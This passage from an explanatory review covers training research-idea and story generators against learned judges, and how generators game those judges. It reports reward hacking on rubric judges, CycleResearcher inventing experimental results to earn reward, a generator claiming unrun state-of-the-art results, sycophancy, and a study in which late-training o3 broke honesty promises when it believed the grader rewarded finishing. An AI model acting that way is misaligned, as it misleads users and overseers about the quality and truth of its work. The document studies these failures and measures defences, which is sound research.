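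Any four drafts that the judge can rank get these same numbers. If all four have broken controls, training still reinforces the least bad one as strongly as it would the best of four excellent proposals. The generator can still improve this way, and ordinary GRPO also makes rewards relative to the group by subtracting the group's mean. But win rates always average 0.5, so the average reward stays flat even if the drafts improve. When a judge marks each draft on a fixed scale, the builder can see whether the average mark is rising.

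The rewards also don't show when the judge has no real preference. Six wins can't be shared equally among four drafts, so even if the judge chose the winner of each pair at random, training would make some drafts more likely and others less. Comparing each pair in both orders and counting contradictory answers as a draw would remove some of this noise, but would take twice as many comparisons.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, train a story generator with a method adopted from earlier work. They pick one draft at random as a reference, compare the others with it, and give each a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Eight drafts need seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but the rewards are coarser. If the reference is the worst draft, the other seven all get the same reward.

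### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues used the round robin to train a generator they call Scientific Thinker. They gave it the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. It reasoned about each paper, then wrote the title and abstract of a follow-up study. A 4-billion-parameter version of their citation-trained judge supplied the reward, even when the generator had 30 billion parameters.

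Tong and colleagues had the trained generator and its untrained version each propose an idea for the same paper. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had more potential impact. Tong and colleagues also trained a second generator, and the judge for this one was the same small model before it was trained on citations. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the untrained one on 200 test papers from each period.

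| Judge that supplied the reward | Papers from January to July | Papers from August to December |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Two equally good generators would each win 50% of the time, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 points. On the earlier papers, the citation-trained judge produced a gain of 31.5 points. The ordinary model, which learned nothing from citations, produced a gain of 23 points, so citation training accounts for the other 8.5 points, or 27% of the gain. On the later papers, citation training accounts for 12.5 of 33 points, or 38%.

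So most of the improvement came from using a small general-purpose model to pick the better idea. That model may have rewarded concrete detail or confident prose, and the three larger models that voted may favor the same qualities. No person compared the ideas, so it is unclear how much of either gain an expert would notice.

Scientific Thinker also competed against the three larger models, and its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after, although it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. Those three models also voted on the winners. The result may therefore understate Scientific Thinker's ability if models tend to vote for their own ideas, or overstate it if they tend to vote for a style that training happened to teach it.

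Tong and colleagues define a generator's ability as the number of citations its ideas can be expected to receive. But nobody has carried out or published these ideas, so they have no citations to count. The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment also scored well before anyone had tried them, but lost their lead once researchers did.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the evaluator shares the judge's preferences. Training the generator on the judge then raises the evaluator's scores, even when the shared preferences have nothing to do with quality.

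Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to reduce this problem. They trained a judge to sort computer science ideas into five levels by yearly citations, and used separate sets of papers to train the judge and the generator. They tested the generator on about 7,500 research goals from other papers. An evaluator model compared each generated idea with the real paper's idea and classified the generated one as impactful or not.

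The table shows how often each of three evaluators gave a yes verdict. The first generator had no special training, the second was trained to imitate ideas from real papers, and the third was also trained with GRPO, using the citation judge as the reward.

| Evaluator | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
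| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

All three evaluators ranked the GRPO-trained generator first, which is some evidence of a real change. However, the share of ideas they rated impactful ranged from 20% to 82% for the same set, so the absolute figures mean very little. Their ratings also differed on whether imitation had helped. All three evaluators come from OpenAI, and a majority vote among them wouldn't remove any bias they share.

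Such evaluators can miss unsupported results, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Given the goal of stopping fake faces from fooling face-recognition systems, the GRPO-trained generator proposed a method and added that it achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had run it. A human reviewer might have asked where those results came from, but Kale and colleagues present this proposal as the strongest of three because it is the most specific.

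### CycleResearcher and its invented results

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already trained a generator on a judge that learned from peer reviews. The system is unusual even among those built on such reviews because it trains a model to write papers. The other three reinforcement learning systems listed in Wu and colleagues' survey of AI peer review train models to write reviews.

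Weng and colleagues trained the judge on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The generator wrote three complete papers from each list of references, and the judge scored them. Training then made the highest-scoring paper more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. To save time, the generator invented its experimental results instead of running experiments. Good results raise a paper's review score, so the generator could earn more reward by inventing better ones. In a paper on the deception study, for example, it could report that its test caught every lying model.

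Training raised the average score the judge gave the generator's papers from 5.12 to 5.36 out of ten. Weng and colleagues then had the generator write up to 100 papers at a time and kept the one the judge scored highest. This raised the average to 7.02, above the 5.69 the judge gave human papers that conferences had accepted. But three experts gave the selected papers an average of 4.8, below the 5.5 that ICLR's reviewers gave the typical submission.

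Stricter scoring by the experts might explain 0.7 points of the 2.2-point gap between them and the judge, because they gave papers by an earlier system, AI Scientist, 3.6, while the judge gave that system's papers 4.3. That leaves 1.5 points unexplained. Selecting the best of 100 papers had added about 1.7 points to the judge's score, so by this rough estimate the experts saw hardly any of that improvement. The samples were small, with each expert scoring ten papers from each system. Having the experts also score some unselected papers would have tested this estimate directly.

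A judge trained on reviews can also be used just to filter ideas. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes one trained on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024 that correctly judged 72% of unseen ideas from 2025. If half of a generator's ideas are good, and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, 72% of the ideas it passes will be good. Filtering doesn't change the generator, so the generator can't learn the judge's mistakes.

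### Fiction generators and human readers

The evidence from fiction is more direct, because people can read the finished stories. Li and colleagues trained their judge on more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, plus other pairs on which several language models agreed. The judge, which writes an analysis before choosing, matched the screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional judge that only gives a score.

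The researchers then used this judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story generator, and human annotators compared its stories with others written for the same 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those it wrote before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of cases, with 10.1% ties, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of cases, with 15.5% ties.

Li and colleagues also trained a generator in the same way on the score-only judge. The annotators preferred stories from the generator trained on the better judge 62.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence than Tong and colleagues have, because only the judge differed and people compared the stories. It suggests that training on a more accurate judge produces better work, at least in stories.

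### Combining the judge with other rewards

Training a generator on a judge of quality can also make it worse at things the judge doesn't score. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing judge on 200,000 pairs labelled by people, then used it alone to train a generator. The generator's writing score rose from 6.14 to 7.05, but its score on a test of following complex instructions fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. Training only on whether a draft followed its instructions improved instruction-following but made the writing worse.

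Their solution is to penalize any draft that breaks an instruction, by just enough to put it below the group's average. In a group of $n$ drafts, let $k$ be the number that break an instruction, $r_{\max}$ the highest reward among those, and $\gamma$ the margin by which they must fall short of the average. The penalty is:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

The same method could handle a broken control in the deception study. Suppose a judge scores four drafts 9, 7, 6 and 5, and the first has a broken control. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (36 + 4 − 27) / 3, or 4.33, which lowers that draft's score to 4.67. The table compares this penalty with setting the draft's reward to zero.

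| Draft | Judge's score | Advantage if a broken control earns zero | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken control | 9 | −1.67 | −1.10 |
| Sound | 7 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Sound | 6 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sound | 5 | 0.19 | −0.73 |

Giving drafts with broken controls a zero mostly teaches the generator to avoid them, and training reinforces even the weakest working draft. The penalty also teaches the generator to prefer better working drafts to weaker ones. A builder might therefore start with zeros while working drafts are rare and switch to the penalty later.

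Gu and colleagues also combined rewards when they trained generators on individual researchers' tastes. They used a personal judge and a general-purpose model that checked each idea for faults such as unsupported claims and poor feasibility. To test each part, they removed it from the system trained on the ratings of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their AI raters, and had Terra compare the resulting ideas with the full system's. Terra chose the full system over the version without the personal judge in 51 of 76 cases, and over the version without the general checks in 69 of 76. As with Scientific Thinker, the specially trained judge helped, but an ordinary model seems to have contributed more.

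### Designing a fair comparison

A convincing test needs experts whose verdicts were not used to train the judge and who don't know which model wrote which draft. Both drafts should also be in the same style. In one test, Gu and colleagues had a model rewrite ideas in neutral language before anyone compared them, so that persuasive wording would count for less.

What a win shows also depends on the opponent. Beating the untrained generator shows that training helped, and beating a generator trained with an ordinary model as the judge shows that the professional record helped. Neither result means that the work is good. In another of Liao and colleagues' tests, a model compared their 32-billion-parameter generator's writing with the best answers that human experts had picked from six leading models. Training nearly tripled the generator's win rate, but only from 3.9% to 11.6%.

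Experts also make mistakes, which hide part of any real gain. Suppose the new generator is truly better in a share $t$ of cases and each expert picks the better draft with probability $p$. The expected share of wins is:

$$w = tp + (1-t)(1-p)$$

The TASTE results imply that researchers are right about 87% of the time on carefully filtered pairs. If the new generator is better in 70% of cases, it should win 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.13 of the comparisons, or about 65%. About 90 comparisons would then give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

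Unfiltered pairs are harder. The TASTE figures imply that researchers are right only about 62% of the time on those, which changes the numbers a great deal:

| New generator truly better in | Experts right 87% of the time | Experts right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 57% wins, 360 comparisons | 52% wins, 3,400 comparisons |
| 70% of cases | 65% wins, 90 comparisons | 55% wins, 850 comparisons |
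| 80% of cases | 72% wins, 40 comparisons | 57% wins, 380 comparisons |

Each comparison should use a different prompt, since repeated verdicts on the same pair of drafts provide little information about other prompts. In TASTE, researchers had six minutes per proposal. At that rate, a pair takes 12 minutes, so 90 pairs would take 18 hours of expert time and 850 would take 170 hours.

Many studies are much smaller. The two PhD researchers in Gu and colleagues' study made 30 comparisons each. Even if the true rate were 65%, a test with 30 comparisons would fail to reach significance about two times in three, so their results are compatible with either a useful improvement or none.

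### TasteVal and measured results

Results, rather than opinions, can settle some questions of taste. TasteVal, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, scores a model's choice of experiments by how much computing the model needs to match an expert. If the best human attempt reaches its final score after 40 hours on a GPU and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

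The benchmark separates judgment from programming skill. The tested model only describes experiments and interprets the reports. A second model, always the same one, writes the code and runs the experiments. The final score comes from test data that the first model never sees, and an auditor checks for cheating. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each of the eight problems under the same conditions.

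Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 has an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between problems. Adding problems would therefore narrow the range more than repeating the same ones.

The same set-up could test a generator trained on professional critique. The trained and untrained versions would plan experiments for the same problems, and the one with better taste should need less computing. A run costs about $282 on average with Opus 5.5, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, so six runs on each of eight problems would cost about $13,500 per generator. Using such results as the reward for a thousand prompts with eight drafts each would cost over $2 million, so a cheap judge would still have to supply most of the reward.

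TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Its problems also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When the scoring method was hidden on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though that is too few problems to be sure of the drop. High scores also didn't require much originality. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the experts' submissions also combined published methods.

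A version for the deception study could use models that researchers had secretly trained to lie about particular facts. Each proposal's score would be the amount of compute its method needed to identify a given share of the lying models, among models the generator had never seen. A proposal with a broken control would score worse, because its method would also flag models that were merely wrong. Experts would still have to judge whether the planted lies resemble the ones a model might learn to tell by itself.

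## How a generator games the judge

A judge learns from work that nobody wrote to score well with it, but training a generator reinforces whatever raises its score, including anything the judge overrates by mistake. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting such mistakes without doing better work.

Suppose nearly all past proposals with a section headed "Controls" came from researchers who had thought hard about their controls. A judge could then predict verdicts well by looking for that section. A generator can learn to add the heading and suitable vocabulary without designing a control that works, and the judge will still reward it. Testing the judge on more past proposals wouldn't reveal the problem, because hardly any of them contain a section like the generator's.

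### Essay-grading programs

Programs that grade student essays first appeared in 1966. Les Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* says that advocates originally defended them by pointing to how closely their scores matched those of human graders. One of the best known is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* puts its agreement with human readers at about 92%, the same as the readers' agreement with each other.

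ETS also looked for weaknesses in e-rater. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) described ways the program might misjudge essays if it were the only grader in a high-stakes test.

Essay-grading programs score features that usually accompany good writing. Perelman, a critic of these programs at MIT, later built a generator called BABEL that produced those features without any meaning. He reports in *BABEL Generator* that the gibberish consistently got high marks from every grading program he tried, including e-rater, which gave one of the two scores on each Graduate Record Exam essay.

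Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, found that e-rater could flag BABEL's essays without adversely affecting a large set of honest ones. They warned that using BABEL was only one way to game the score. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that no student could use.

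He was probably right about students, who get few attempts at an exam. A generator in training gets thousands of scored attempts, so it can find such weaknesses without anyone designing a tool like BABEL for it. The exam also had a second score as a backup, whereas the judge often supplies the whole reward during training.

### Quality rises, peaks and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a generator can raise its score from a judge before its work gets worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller judges on those labels, and then trained generators to score well with the smaller judges.

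As optimisation went on, true quality first rose and then fell, while the judge's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call the second phase *overoptimisation*. They measured how far a generator had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same text. With $d$ as its square root, the simplest case is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. True quality then follows:

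$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

$\alpha$ reflects how useful the judge is at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The table shows the curve for invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
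| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, described by a different formula.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If quality and the judge's error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a draft is:

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

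Suppose a judge's score is the draft's quality plus an independent error, and the two have equal variance. A draft that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than average. A higher score still means better work on average. Quality falls as scores rise only if something else goes wrong, such as the judge's errors growing as drafts become less like anything it learned from.

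Larger judges and more training data delayed the decline in true quality. Larger generators gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more. Penalising the generator for drifting from its starting point, as GRPO does, had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate judge, and found that correcting for length did not fix the problem.

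These models are old, but a newer study addresses a question they left open, which is how much optimisation a record of a given size can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived this rule and found that it fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Suppose the judge is trained on $M$ comparisons and the generator's KL divergence from its starting model is limited to $K$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation doesn't improve the generator's output and may make it worse.

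More data therefore helps slowly. Tong and colleagues' citation record has 68 times as many pairs as the one Mule and colleagues used to predict benchmark results. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the larger record would support only about 21% more improvement. Random disagreement between reviewers lowers the gain but doesn't change the shape of the rule. The theory assumes that label errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a bias that reviewers share.

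### Measuring false credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how models game judges that mark answers against a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted criteria, and the judge marked each criterion as met or not met.

One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria, but its grades were never used as the reward. Before training, the weak judge's grades matched the panel's on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge's matched on 92% of both.

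Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a draft of the deception study newly earns credit for its control (weight 0.35) and its sample size (weight 0.25). If the whole panel rejects the credit for the control but accepts the credit for the sample size, the rate is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or 58%.

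Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. With larger generators (14 and 32 billion parameters), the rate in medicine under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

These rates cover only new credits, so part of the rise may come from the definition. When a generator runs out of real improvements to make, false credits become a larger share of the new ones even if they are no more common than before. However, the rates probably understate the number of false credits, since one panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit.

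HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, gives better evidence that the answers got worse. When the generator was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and hardly fell.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have given little warning of this. The weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with human experts on about 3,200 medical judgments. The strong judge scored 80.2, and the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The weak judge was about 4 points behind on ordinary answers, but it gave about seven times as many false credits during training.

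### Three kinds of marking error

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model explain 53,447 false credits and sort them into three types, which turned out to be almost equally common.

In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, a deception proposal might name a control but not explain how it separates lying from honest error. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as a reason a reader could guess but the text never gave. In the remaining 29%, the judge credited an answer that was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but did not make the specific point required.

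The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors but seems to make the same kinds.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In many cases, therefore, the credit depended very little on the content it was supposed to reward.

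### Satisfying the rubric and getting worse

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward bad work if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in medicine by having the panel compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

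The panel also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rubrics taken from reviewers' comments may have a similar imbalance, because reviewers can more easily ask for a missing comparison than list every way a proposal could mislead.

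The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. When judging without the rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. No human compared the two sets of answers. Still, a drop of nearly a point in factual correctness is more than a matter of taste, and could be dangerous in medicine.

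### Learning to please the grader

Besides learning a judge's specific weaknesses, a generator may learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that, regardless of what its users or developers intended. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other claimed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders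 wanted the task finished at any cost.

Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

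Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. On 14 coding tests, the model also tended to favor the grader's supposed wishes over those of users or developers more as training went on, although the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' wishes without mentioning a grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

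The training run involved unreleased versions of o3, aimed to improve the model's general abilities, and did not use reviewers' verdicts. We can only guess whether training on professional critique would have the same effect. If it did, correcting the judge would change what the generator did to satisfy it, but the generator would still be trying to satisfy the judge. It might propose sound controls only when it expected someone to check them.

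### Defences and their measured effects

Using a stronger judge had the clearest benefit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the exploitation rate and reduced the drop in overall quality, measured without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the trained models were still worse than the originals by that measure, and strong judges cost much more to run.

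Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a simpler change, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The same reduced rubric applies to all the drafts in a GRPO group, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. The table shows scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the 8-billion-parameter generator. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

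| Share of criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did little to raise the peak. Dropping similar criteria together worked somewhat better, because no near-duplicate was left to reward the same shortcut. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the drafts.

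The same table supports stopping early. In science, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5, ten points more than the best late average with dropped criteria. But the peak is hard to recognize when it comes, because the training judge's score keeps rising past it.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. They show the generator the rubric, let it write answers, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the generator learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities get closer. When they stop converging, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. However, it would not have revealed that the rubric was rewarding long, inaccurate answers, because it only measures progress towards meeting the rubric.

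A builder can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single pass.

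Generators trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more criteria. When a model merely described possible faults instead of writing out the faulty answers, accuracy was only 71.7%.

Fan and Yoon adapt the rubric during training. After each stage, a model rewrites vague criteria using the generator's latest answers, and criteria the generator often fails are given more weight. An answer earns credit for a criterion only if it contains the required content and supports it. On a hard set of HealthBench questions, the method scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric.

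Retraining from scratch with only the final rubric recovered 5% of the full method's gain on that test and 21% on a dental one. Fan and Yoon take this as a sign that a rubric works best when it matches the generator's current mistakes. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single run. With the 4-billion-parameter generator, a GRPO variant that kept the rubric fixed scored 13.3 on the HealthBench questions, slightly more than the adaptive method's 13.0.

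None of these studies measured the effect of the most obvious defence, which is to ask experts for new verdicts on the generator's current drafts. Fan and Yoon's revisions had to improve agreement with a reference panel made up of models rather than experts. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, retrained a judge on outputs from a model that had learned to exploit it, but no expert judged those outputs either. With one generator, the retraining cut the rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 68% to 43%.

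Judging 50 drafts at each of ten points in training would take 50 hours at TASTE's rate of six minutes per proposal. That is feasible for an important model, and the verdicts would be more useful if the drafts included some on which the judge and a stronger model disagreed. A blind comparison only at the end of training would not show when the decline began.

### When the record itself is wrong

Nearly all these defences make the reward match the rubric or the record more closely, which may not help if reviewers were wrong.

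If reviewers of deception proposals miss broken controls as often as medical reviewers missed planted errors, a judge that learned to predict their verdicts perfectly would often reward proposals with broken controls. The generator could then earn high scores without exploiting any errors beyond the reviewers' own, and a stronger judge would only reproduce those errors more accurately.

Averaging several judges has the same limitation if they all learned from the same verdicts. Beigi and colleagues point out that this also weakens a rival defence, which looks for outputs on which two judges disagree. If both judges have the same bias, they won't disagree about outputs that exploit it, so the defence misses those outputs.

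Randomly dropping criteria doesn't remove a mistaken one. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that it leaves each criterion's relative influence unchanged on average, before GRPO rescales the scores. Fan and Yoon's revisions are designed to preserve the original requirements, so a bad requirement would remain. Stopping early limits how far the generator follows a bad record, but also what it learns from the good parts.

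Repairing the rubric in advance has a better chance, because the model that looks for faults can use knowledge that isn't in the rubric. It could flag a broken control as fatal to a study even if no reviewer had ever complained of one. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this model's errors can end up in the rubric. Models can also miss such faults, as they missed most of the planted errors in Fang and colleagues' test.

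New expert verdicts help only if the new experts don't share the old reviewers' bias. Hiring more reviewers from the same conference would mostly correct the judge's errors in predicting that conference's verdicts. Recruiting people from another field, or giving specialists an hour to check only the experimental control, would be better. For some proposals, the builder could run the experiment and use the result.

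A builder could also use Fan and Yoon's deletion test to check the judge without relying on old verdicts. The builder would take the generator's current drafts of the deception study, remove the part that makes the control work, and have the judge score them again. The scores should fall, whether or not past reviewers would have noticed the change. If they don't, the builder should stop training on that judge, however well it predicts the old verdicts.
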